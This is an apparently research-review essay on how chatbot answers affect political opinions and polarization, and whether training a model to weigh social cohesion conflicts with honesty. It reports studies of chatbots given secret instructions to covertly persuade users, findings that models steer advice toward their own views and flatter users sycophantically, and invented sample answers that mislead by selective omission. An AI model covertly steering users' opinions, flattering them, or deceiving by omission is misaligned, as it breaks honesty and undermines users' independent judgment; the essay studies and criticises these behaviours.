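People who ask a chatbot about immigration may get a slanted answer even if nobody has instructed it to change their minds, which is the usual case. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 1,019 real political questions from ChatGPT users to five other models. A panel of three AI judges rated most of the answers neutral, but every model gave more liberal than conservative answers. The gap ranged from 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) also reports that models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions.

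Early studies suggested that such slants could influence users. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. In one task, people used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among four services and could ask the model for advice.

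Users from both parties moved towards the slant of the model they consulted. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education funding by an average of 5.7 percent and gave veterans 5.5 percent more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version gave education 5.0 percent more and cut public safety funding by 6.6 percent. About half of the people who used a slanted model noticed the slant, but they changed their answers as much as those who didn't. The slanted versions used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things, such as safety or fairness.

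This is good evidence that emphasis can influence people, but the researchers created the slant deliberately. They put hidden text in front of each message, and on some subjects they told the model which side to take. Most users also knew little about the subjects, so they had few existing opinions about them. Nearly half asked the model how it would divide the budget, which invites influence more than a factual question does.

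*Hidden Persuaders (2024)* examined models that were not designed to persuade. While Joe Biden was still a candidate in the 2024 US election, the models favored him. Biden supporters and neutral voters who received more favorable answers about him tended to shift further toward him. This is only a correlation, and people who were already warming to Biden may have asked questions that led to favorable answers.

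Aldahoul and colleagues ran a better test of unintended influence. They asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, the police and taxes. For each topic, they picked the models whose own answers leaned furthest left and furthest right. Some participants talked for three minutes to a model that was told to argue for its side. Others talked to the same models when they were told only to stay on topic. A control group had no conversation, and another group talked to a model that presented both sides. Everyone then said whether they supported a specific policy.

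Instructing a model to argue increased its influence by 10.6 percentage points. Models without those instructions had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points). The paper's headline figure, an average shift of 3.5 points across all conversations, therefore comes from the models instructed to argue.

The researchers decided in advance on the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and their data rule out an effect that large for the natural conversations. They could still have missed a shift of a point or two. They also measured opinions only once, right after a short conversation, so they could not see whether small effects build up over months.

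A deliberate slant had more effect in a pilot study by Velez and colleagues. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to persuade them to see social media more positively or to give a balanced account. The positive version made attitudes more favorable by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Because the chatbot was trying to persuade, this result is compatible with finding no detectable effect from natural conversations.

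### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence on everyday use. They built a chatbot with most of the features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026 the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

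- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the secret instructions.
- The open group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

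The chatbot's secret instructions allowed it to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the subject fitted naturally.

Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 1 percent of the others. The single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a referendum. By that measure, the open chatbot shifted 21 percent of votes and the stealth one shifted 1 percent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

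One reason for the difference is that the stealth chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of its conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw it mentioned. The researchers had tried to create more openings by adding economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. They had also chosen basic income because it comes up naturally when people ask about work or money.

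A simple correction shows how much this matters. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, then

effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This effect is still only a fifth of the open conversation's, so a shortage of openings can't be the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more. The arguments were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. That fits the finding that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information.

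The effect may also have faded quickly. Attitudes changed by 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. The effect did not appear to grow across the weekly surveys as the arguments accumulated, which is evidence against the worry that a chatbot's small influences add up over time.

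Even with this mild treatment, users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly. A more forceful chatbot would change more minds, but more users would notice, and so would outside auditors who compared its answers.

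A determined company might still change attitudes more than this chatbot did. It could train a model to persuade, which the researchers did not do, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. But few people have firm opinions about basic income, and Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a more polarized issue.

### From surveys to elections

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a subject they had not chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with AI. Nature Asia pointed out that participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put some on guard, but it also made sure that they heard the argument.

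On their own, people rarely ask chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of them, and users asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01 percent. Politics, policy and social issues together came up in 5.75 percent. People who start these conversations are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

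Little is known about how long the effects last. Fisher, Feng and colleagues measured opinions only at the end of the session, as did Aldahoul and colleagues. The experiments that contacted people again did so after a month or two, and the political ones found that more than half of the effect had disappeared. Velez and colleagues canceled a survey planned for four weeks after the first because the stealth effect was so small, so they don't know whether the 21-point shift from the open conversation lasted.

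Real voters also hear opposing arguments. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, the model argued for one position in each conversation, and no opponent was there to rebut it. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people who talked to a model that presented both sides ended up with much the same opinions as people who had no conversation. If each party had an equally persuasive chatbot and voters used both, much of the influence would probably cancel out, but it wouldn't if Democrats and Republicans used different chatbots.

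A politician who calls a chatbot biased may weaken its influence, whether or not the accusation is fair. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had people discuss their political misconceptions with a chatbot. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among those who first read a strong warning that the chatbot was politically biased.

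People can change their answers to a survey without changing their votes. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which campaign advertisements slightly improved people's opinions of a candidate but changed vote choice by only 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The 21-point shift in the basic income experiment was also in survey answers, which the researchers counted as votes. Participants gave them minutes after the argument, with nothing at stake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the influence goes beyond stated opinions. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close race if it were real and lasted until election day.

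### How much a cohesion weight could change

Immigration came up in about 0.3 percent of conversations on the platform that Velez and colleagues built. Someone who had ten conversations a week, the number they paid for, would discuss it about

10 × 52 × 0.003 ≈ 1.6 times a year

Other answers could affect attitudes to immigrants indirectly, and some people would ask far more often than this. But for a typical user, weighing cohesion would change very few answers about immigration. A company with 100 million such users would still give about 160 million of those answers a year, so their combined effect could matter even if each had little effect.

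A user who asks whether immigrants commit more crime has raised the subject himself, so the natural conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues tested are a closer match than the stealth experiment. The researchers compared models from opposite ends of the range and still found no detectable effect on policy opinions. A cohesion weight that changed only the tone of an answer, or the order of its facts, would probably make a smaller difference than switching between those models.

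Factual beliefs may be easier to change. If a user wrongly believes that immigrants fill American prisons, the experiments on conspiracy theories and political misconceptions suggest that a clear answer with good evidence could change his mind considerably. A model trained only for accuracy would give him that answer. But the experiments mostly did not measure whether correcting a belief like this also makes people feel warmer towards immigrants.

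If natural answers hardly change opinions, supporters have less harm to point to, and opponents have less reason to worry that a gentler tone would damage people's independence of mind. A developer who wanted a larger effect could have the model argue for good relations between groups, using many facts chosen to support the case. But people notice such open persuasion. In the basic income experiment, users rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that chatted about autumn.

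## Whether AI answers divide or unite the public

A chatbot can change people's opinions without dividing or uniting them. Suppose two neighbors score 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale of support for immigration. If a chatbot moves both of them up 5 points, they are still 60 points apart. Moving only the neighbor at 20 would shrink the gap to 55, and moving only the one at 80 would widen it to 65. Most persuasion experiments report the average shift, which doesn't show whether the gap changed.

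Experiments that measure polarization itself have found effects in both directions. People's opinions tend to become more moderate when a chatbot challenges them and more extreme when it agrees with them. In most of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot how to behave, so the results are better evidence of the effects chatbots can have than of the effects they have in everyday use.

### The Financial Times analysis

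The best-known evidence that ordinary chatbots unite people is Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 newspaper column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He reported that the most popular chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations towards the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them about as strongly towards the center-left. Hardliners on both sides moved towards the middle on average, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

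No real users took part. James Rosen-Birch, who criticized the column in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users and gave half of them opinions based on survey data. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). The simulated users discussed politics with each chatbot, and Burn-Murdoch then estimated their new opinions with a weighted average:

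new opinion = 0.8 × user's old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's opinion

A user at 90 who talks to a chatbot at 60 therefore ends up at 84. Rosen-Birch objects that nothing justifies the 20 percent. Burn-Murdoch cited experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those experiments used chatbots instructed to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues tested natural conversations with chatbots and found no detectable effect on policy opinions, so 20 percent is probably far too high for everyday use.

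Much of the result is also built into the formula. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, averaging brings any two users 20 percent closer together, so even a chatbot with extreme views would appear to unite people. If a chatbot instead agrees with each user, the formula leaves their opinions unchanged, but experiments with real people have found that agreement makes opinions more extreme. The column is reasonable evidence that chatbots give fairly moderate answers, even to people with strong views, but it provides little evidence of how those answers affect readers.

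### Chatbots that argue back

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) asked 1,035 Americans about the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, and picked the issue on which each person was most extreme. A chatbot then argued against that person's opinion in one of three styles. It was either blunt, receptive (it hedged and acknowledged the person's view), or receptive while also asking questions, as a good listener would. A control group chatted about firefighters.

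Opinions became less extreme whether the chatbot was blunt or a good listener, by just under 0.3 standard deviations in both cases compared with a control group that chatted about firefighters. But the style of argument changed how people felt about their opponents. People who talked to the good listener became warmer towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 standard deviations more than the control group and 0.55 more than people who talked to the blunt chatbot. They were also more willing to talk to a person with the opposite opinion. The blunt chatbot seems to have left people colder towards opponents than the control chat did, at least on the feeling thermometer. Ratings of opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence did not show this.

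The persuasion experiments suggested that a cohesion weight that changes only tone would have little effect on policy opinions, and tone made no difference to opinions here either. It did affect feelings, which are arguably more important for cohesion. If a model gives the figures on immigrants and crime without sneering at anyone, two users may still disagree about immigration but think slightly better of each other. Politeness may not be enough, though, since the receptive chatbot that asked no questions left people no warmer towards opponents than the firefighter chat did. Hruschka and Appel also measured feelings only right after the conversation.

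In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) told a chatbot to move people to the middle of a seven-point opinion scale. In the first experiment, 811 Americans had up to six minutes to discuss US support for Ukraine with a chatbot. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15 percent, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and opinions remained more moderate a month later. People said they better understood those who disagreed with them, but they did not feel warmer towards them. They enjoyed the conversation less and trusted the chatbot less than a control group did, perhaps because Walter had told the control group's chatbot to make people feel validated.

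A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with a written list of the same arguments and with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus for changing someone's mind. Walter found no significant difference among the three. If the list works as well as the chatbot, balanced information may account for most of the effect, and a developer could provide that without training a model to moderate anyone's views.

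Walter's chatbot also shows why reducing issue polarization is an awkward goal. The middle option on Ukraine was to keep support at its current level, which is itself a policy people can oppose for good reasons. Hruschka and Appel add that polarization sometimes rises because a minority demands equal rights, and they don't think a chatbot should moderate a dispute when one side's position is racist or otherwise undemocratic.

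### Chatbots that play the other side

Partisans often have mistaken ideas about each other, and a chatbot can correct some of them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,960 Americans took part, testing chatbots that played a typical member of the other party. One advantage of these chatbots is that people are less reluctant to talk to them than to a real opponent. The average participant would spend almost ten minutes thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation about immigration with a real opponent, but only five minutes to avoid one with the chatbot.

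In one of the experiments, 500 people talked to the chatbot for ten minutes about environmental policy. Afterwards they guessed the other party's opinions more accurately and rated its members 4.3 points warmer on the feeling thermometer. Democrats, who had thought Republicans were much more hostile to green products than they are, gained the most. The chatbot also exaggerated Republicans' views, but less than Democrats had. A chatbot like this could mislead someone who started with an accurate picture of the other party.

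The conversations had a modest effect on behavior. After five minutes with the chatbot, 67 percent of people chose to talk to a real opponent instead of contemplating death, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. But most of the warmth faded within a week. In the last experiment, which included only Democrats, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

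Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested which conversations reduce polarization. They had 1,983 partisans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. They compared the results with a conversation in which someone from the person's own party agrees, because people have that kind of political conversation most often.

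Affective polarization, usually measured as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, was 5.3 points lower when the chatbot posed as an opponent who agreed, mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. It was 3.1 points lower when the chatbot posed as an ally who disagreed, mostly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Both are improvements by this measure, but it is hard to see how a society becomes more cohesive when people like their own party less.

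People felt better about the other party without changing their own opinions on the issue. But they found these conversations less satisfying, and nearly all the effects of a single conversation had disappeared a month later. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a more lasting effect.

### Helping people talk to each other

A chatbot can also mediate conversations between people. Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an early example by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues. Pairs of people who disagreed about gun control chatted online while an AI system suggested more constructive wording for their messages. In the published study, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) found that the suggestions improved the conversations without changing people's policy opinions.

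The Habermas Machine goes further and writes statements that a whole group can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how free and equal discussion can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
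2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and group members' opinions tended to move closer together. The successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's opinion.

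The people in these groups had agreed to look for common ground, and each could object to the result. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigrants and crime hasn't agreed to that, and nobody from the other side is there to object. The system also doesn't check facts. It might help a town agree on how many refugees to take in, but a group's agreement isn't evidence of how many immigrants go to prison.

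### Chatbots that agree

The main evidence that chatbots can divide people comes from research on sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants discussed gun control in the first experiment and abortion, immigration and universal healthcare in the second, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026). Some people talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others to one instructed to question them.

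Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the disagreeable one highly biased.

The third experiment separated the effects of flattery from those of one-sided facts. One-sided facts were the main cause of more extreme attitudes, while flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer who removed the flattery but let the model keep choosing facts to suit the user would therefore fix the less serious problem. It would be better to give every user the same relevant facts. People who want accuracy or even-handedness already ask for this, so it doesn't require training the model to weigh social cohesion.

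*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that one-sided examples can mislead even a perfectly logical person. The chatbot picks examples that fit what the user already believes, and the user takes them for a fair sample. Suppose a man is 60 percent sure that immigration increases crime, and each example he hears is twice as likely to occur if he is right as if he is wrong. After three examples, his odds of being right seem to be

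(0.6 / 0.4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1

He is now 92 percent sure. His neighbor, who began 60 percent sure of the opposite, hears three examples that support her view and becomes 92 percent sure of it. Their mild disagreement has become a strong one, even though every example may be true.

In the accompanying experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident during the task. Its effect on them was similar to that of a chatbot instructed to supply confirming examples. This suggests that a chatbot can have this effect without anyone asking for it, though results from a number puzzle may not apply to politics.

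Ordinary chatbots are clearly sycophantic in personal matters. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. It is less clear how sycophantic they are about politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six AI systems on political topics with scripted users who were identical except for their stated politics. GPT consistently adjusted its answers to suit the user. Grok did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to take a position with most users, and it engaged more with conservatives but did not adapt to their views. Gemma almost always declined to take a position. Because models differ and their behavior can change from one version to the next, any general claim that AI divides or unites people is likely to be wrong about some products.

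Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that in a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77 percent wished AI were better at correcting them and offering other viewpoints. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, however, people chose the chatbot that agreed with them. A company that followed its users' choices would therefore build a more agreeable chatbot than the one users say they want.

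An AI's agreement with its users may also weaken cohesion outside politics. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. Someone who comes to find friends more tiring than a chatbot may lose some of their sense of belonging.

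### Do the parties use different chatbots?

Even chatbots that don't flatter their users could divide a country if each party's supporters used a different one. Earlier experiments found that Grok attracted more Republicans and Claude more Democrats, but few Americans use either. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent used Gemini, 8 percent used Grok and 6 percent used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

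Popular chatbots have users from both parties. EMI's *From “I’ve Heard of That” to “I Use It”*, a market-research survey, found that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that chatbots ranked in a similar order of popularity in each party. Campaign professionals are more divided. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that in a survey of these professionals, Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and Grok's users were almost all Republicans. Their choices could affect voters, who read campaign messages.

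People who use the same chatbot don't necessarily get the same answers. Companies are adding memory to their products, and CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) warns that this could insulate people from the truth. If ChatGPT's memory records that one neighbor is conservative and the other liberal, and it adjusts its answers as GPT did in the audit, the neighbors are in effect using different chatbots. Surveys of which products people use wouldn't detect this sorting.

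### Narrower opinions

A chatbot might bring people together by leading them all to the same answer. That would be a separate harm, even if everyone became friendlier. For example, a town meeting on immigration might include 40 people who want more immigrants, 40 who want fewer, and 20 with other ideas, such as letting each region set its own number. If they all asked the same chatbot beforehand and many adopted the compromise it suggested, the two large groups would move closer together and polarization would fall. But fewer people would propose regional numbers, which might have been the best idea.

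The evidence for this kind of narrowing mostly concerns how people write, not what they think. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two experiments in which people joined discussions on simulated social media sites. When they saw an AI summary of the discussion, they wrote better comments that were not systematically more toxic. But their comments also resembled the summary more closely, and they participated less. If the summary left out an argument, fewer people may have made it.

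*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study a similar trade-off in writing. If everyone uses the same assistant, their writing may become easier to understand but more alike. Personalized assistants can preserve variety under some conditions. Personalization is risky in politics, however, because an assistant that adapts to each user's opinions may start agreeing with them. A developer could instead have one model present the same range of views to everyone, including some that neither party holds.

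Any narrowing of opinion is probably slow, because ordinary AI answers seem to have little effect on what people think. But a developer who trained a model to reduce polarization would have a particular reason to watch for it, since the model could score well by leading everyone to the same opinion. To detect this, researchers would have to measure how much opinions vary within each party as well as how far apart the parties are.

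### From individuals to a country

Changing what people see doesn't always change how divided they are. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers experiment on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by the company's algorithm. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language. Neither affective nor issue polarization changed significantly.

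Another of the experiments tested the idea that people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,000 users they studied. This too had no measurable effect on polarization.

These results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot's slant or flattery must polarize a country, but they do not prove that feeds are harmless. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta's emergency measures around the election temporarily changed its ordinary feed, so the comparison may not reflect how the feed usually worked. Some later experiments that targeted hostile posts directly did change people's feelings.

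The experiments also could not detect effects that spread from person to person. Everyone in them had the same politicians and news programs. If Facebook's algorithm had made politicians more insulting, people with the chronological feed would have heard the insults too. Comparing the two groups would have shown no difference, even though the algorithm had made the whole country angrier. A similar experiment on a chatbot would miss its effects on how journalists or campaigns write.

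For chatbots, the more obvious problem is that large effects on a few people make little difference to a national average. Suppose one in ten Americans had the conversation that made people 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. The average would rise by only

0.1 × 4.3 ≈ 0.4 points

Most of that would probably be gone in a week. By comparison, the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other one grew by 27 points between 1980 and 2020. The people who would have such a conversation may also be atypical. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 9 percent of undecided voters said they were likely to use a chatbot for political information, compared with 15 percent of those voting for Democrats and 17 percent of those voting for Republicans.

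### A study that could settle the question

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that companies' records of real conversations are more realistic than experiments but can't establish what caused what. If people who use an agreeable chatbot have extreme opinions, the chatbot may have made them extreme, or they may have chosen it because it agreed with them.

A better study would randomly assign whole towns to different versions of a popular chatbot for at least a year. Some towns would get the ordinary model, some a model trained only for even-handedness, and some a model also trained to weigh social cohesion. Comparing the last two groups would show whether weighing cohesion adds anything to even-handedness. Researchers would survey residents, including those who never use the chatbot, before, during and several months after the trial. If non-users also became warmer towards the other party,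 the effect must have spread through conversations, local news or politics.

The surveys would need to measure how people feel about their opponents, how far apart they are on policy, and how varied their opinions are. They should also test whether people know basic facts, such as how often immigrants go to prison, in case the model made people friendlier by leaving them less informed.

The study would have to be large. Suppose researchers want to detect a 1-point change on the feeling thermometer, which is more than the gap between the parties' ratings grew in a typical year. People's ratings of their opponents have a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the first survey explains two-thirds of that variation, about 14 points remain unexplained. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

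2 × 2.8² × 14² / 1² ≈ 3,100 people

That assumes independent individuals, but people in the same town tend to resemble each other. With 100 people surveyed per town and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the number grows by a factor of

1 + 99 × 0.02 ≈ 3

Each group would then need about 9,200 people in 92 towns. A large AI company could afford this, but it would have to tell residents about the trial, let them opt out, and allow independent researchers to publish the results.

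Researchers can run smaller trials without a company's help, as Velez and colleagues did with their own chatbot. The same design could test how a cohesion weight affects individual users. But it would miss any effect that spreads from person to person, because voters scattered across three states would rarely meet each other.

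## Whether weighing cohesion conflicts with honesty

Suppose a trial found that a model trained to weigh social cohesion made people warmer towards each other. The model might have done this by being polite or by hiding how often immigrants go to prison. Almost everyone accepts politeness and rejects making up figures. Cases are harder to judge when every sentence is true but the model chose the sentences for their effect on readers.

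### From tone to falsehood

The table lists six ways a model could change its answer to the question about immigrants and crime, roughly from the most honest to the least.

| Change | Example | Conflict with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous tone | The model grants that the question is a reasonable one | None, if the model sounds as certain as the evidence allows |
| Order of points | The model puts the most reassuring figure first | Slight in a short answer, greater in a long one |
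| Added context | The model mentions that most people in both groups never go to prison | None, unless the context suggests something untrue |
| Omission of a relevant fact | The model leaves out differences between countries of origin | Serious, if the fact would change what the user concludes |
| Vagueness | The model says only that the subject is complicated | Serious, if the evidence is clear |
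| False statement | The model says that immigrants never commit more crime in any country | Complete |

The ranking is only approximate. A user who gets a vague answer may notice that she has learned nothing and look elsewhere, but she has no reason to do so if the answer is confident and leaves out one fact.

Tone can also mislead, because readers use it to judge how certain a claim is. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70 percent confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer flatly, people who trust it will be wrong 30 percent of the time. A model that tries to be gentle can make the opposite mistake and sound too unsure. "Some research suggests that immigrants may be incarcerated less often" sounds considerate towards readers who think otherwise, but it makes a well-documented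 difference in American incarceration rates sound like a guess. A model can be courteous to these readers and still state the figures with confidence.

Added context can mislead by suggesting an explanation. If a model reports a high crime rate among immigrants and immediately adds that many immigrants are poor, readers will assume that poverty explains the rate, when it may explain only part of it.

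### Where deception begins

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying from misleading. Roughly, a person lies by saying something she believes to be false when others expect her to be truthful. She misleads if she gets someone to believe a falsehood without stating it. In one of Saul's examples, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he has since been killed. If the doctor answers that her son was happy and healthy when he saw him yesterday, he hasn't lied, but the woman will die believing her son is alive.

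The philosopher Paul Grice explained why this works. Listeners assume that a speaker will provide as much relevant information as the conversation calls for. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only his good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because a teacher who thought he was good at it would have said so. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about immigrants and crime will assume that there is no large difference between groups if the answer doesn't mention one.

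Saul argues that misleading is usually no better than lying, though many people think it is. She imagines a man who wants to kill a dinner guest with a peanut allergy and has cooked the meal in peanut oil. When the guest asks, the man truthfully replies that he didn't put any peanuts in it, but his careful wording doesn't excuse him.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that a listener is partly responsible for what she infers. This reply has some force with chatbots, because the user can ask a follow-up question. If she asks whether crime rates differ by country of origin, a model that misleads only by leaving out facts will give her a true answer, unlike a model that lies. But she has to suspect that something is missing before she can ask about it.

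On this account, a model can deceive without stating anything false. An omission is deceptive when it leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief about what she asked and the speaker left the fact out for that purpose. It is unclear whether a model has purposes in the relevant sense, but its developer certainly does. A developer could object that it wanted to calm readers, not mislead them. That is a good defense if readers would be just as calm knowing the truth, but if they are calm only because they believe something false, the developer is relying on that false belief to achieve its aim.

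### The crime question in two countries

Immigrants in the United States are incarcerated less often than the US-born. In Sweden, by contrast, a 2021 study by the National Council for Crime Prevention, a government agency, found that people born abroad were about 2.5 times as likely to be registered by the police as crime suspects between 2015 and 2018 as people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, sex and income, but it didn't disappear. The two countries' figures aren't directly comparable, because the US figures count people who are incarcerated and the Swedish figures count suspects.

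For the United States, a plain accurate answer might read as follows. (All the answers here are invented.)

> Judging by incarceration, immigrants don't commit more crime than people born in the US. They are about 60 percent less likely to be incarcerated, though the rate varies a lot by country of origin. Deportation may explain some of the gap, and incarceration depends on police and courts as well as on crime.

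A model that adjusted only its tone would keep all of those facts:

> That's a reasonable question, and people on every side of the immigration debate care about the answer. Immigrants are about 60 percent less likely than people born in the US to be incarcerated, which suggests that they commit less crime. The rate varies a lot by country of origin. Deportation may explain some of the gap, and incarceration depends on police and courts as well as on crime.

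This version misleads by selection:

> No. Immigrants are about 60 percent less likely to be incarcerated than people born in the US, and their rate has been below that of US-born white men since 1960.

Both figures are correct, but a reader would wrongly believe that the rate is about equally low for immigrants from every country, and would take the whole gap as proof that immigrants commit less crime. She would still be right about the main point, that immigrants are incarcerated less often.

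For Sweden, the plain answer is less comfortable:

> Judging by police records, yes. People born abroad were about 2.5 times as likely to be crime suspects in 2015–2018 as people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents. Differences in age, sex and income explain only part of the gap. Most immigrants were not suspected of anything, and a suspect is not necessarily guilty.

With a gentler tone, it might read:

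> People in Sweden argue about this a lot, and it makes sense to want the figures. In 2015–2018, people born abroad were about 2.5 times as likely to be crime suspects as people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents. Differences in age, sex and income explain only part of that gap. You can't infer much about any one person from these figures, since most immigrants were not suspected of anything, and a suspect is not necessarily guilty.

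The misleading version is also made up of true statements:

> Most immigrants in Sweden were not suspected of any crime in 2015–2018, and those who were suspected were not necessarily guilty. Age, sex and income all affect how likely someone is to become a suspect, wherever they were born.

A reader would probably conclude from this that immigrants in Sweden are suspected of crimes about as often as anyone else, or at least as often as other people of the same age and income. Both beliefs are false, so the Swedish omission left her with the wrong answer to her question, rather than too simple a picture, as the American one did.

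Giving cohesion the same weight can be nearly harmless in one country and seriously deceptive in another. Training a model to protect immigrants from hostility makes it only slightly less honest where the main figure already favors them. A developer that tested its model only on American questions might therefore conclude that weighing cohesion never conflicts with honesty. Conversely, a model trained to avoid alienating people who distrust immigrants might play down the 60 percent figure in the United States and give the Swedish one without context.

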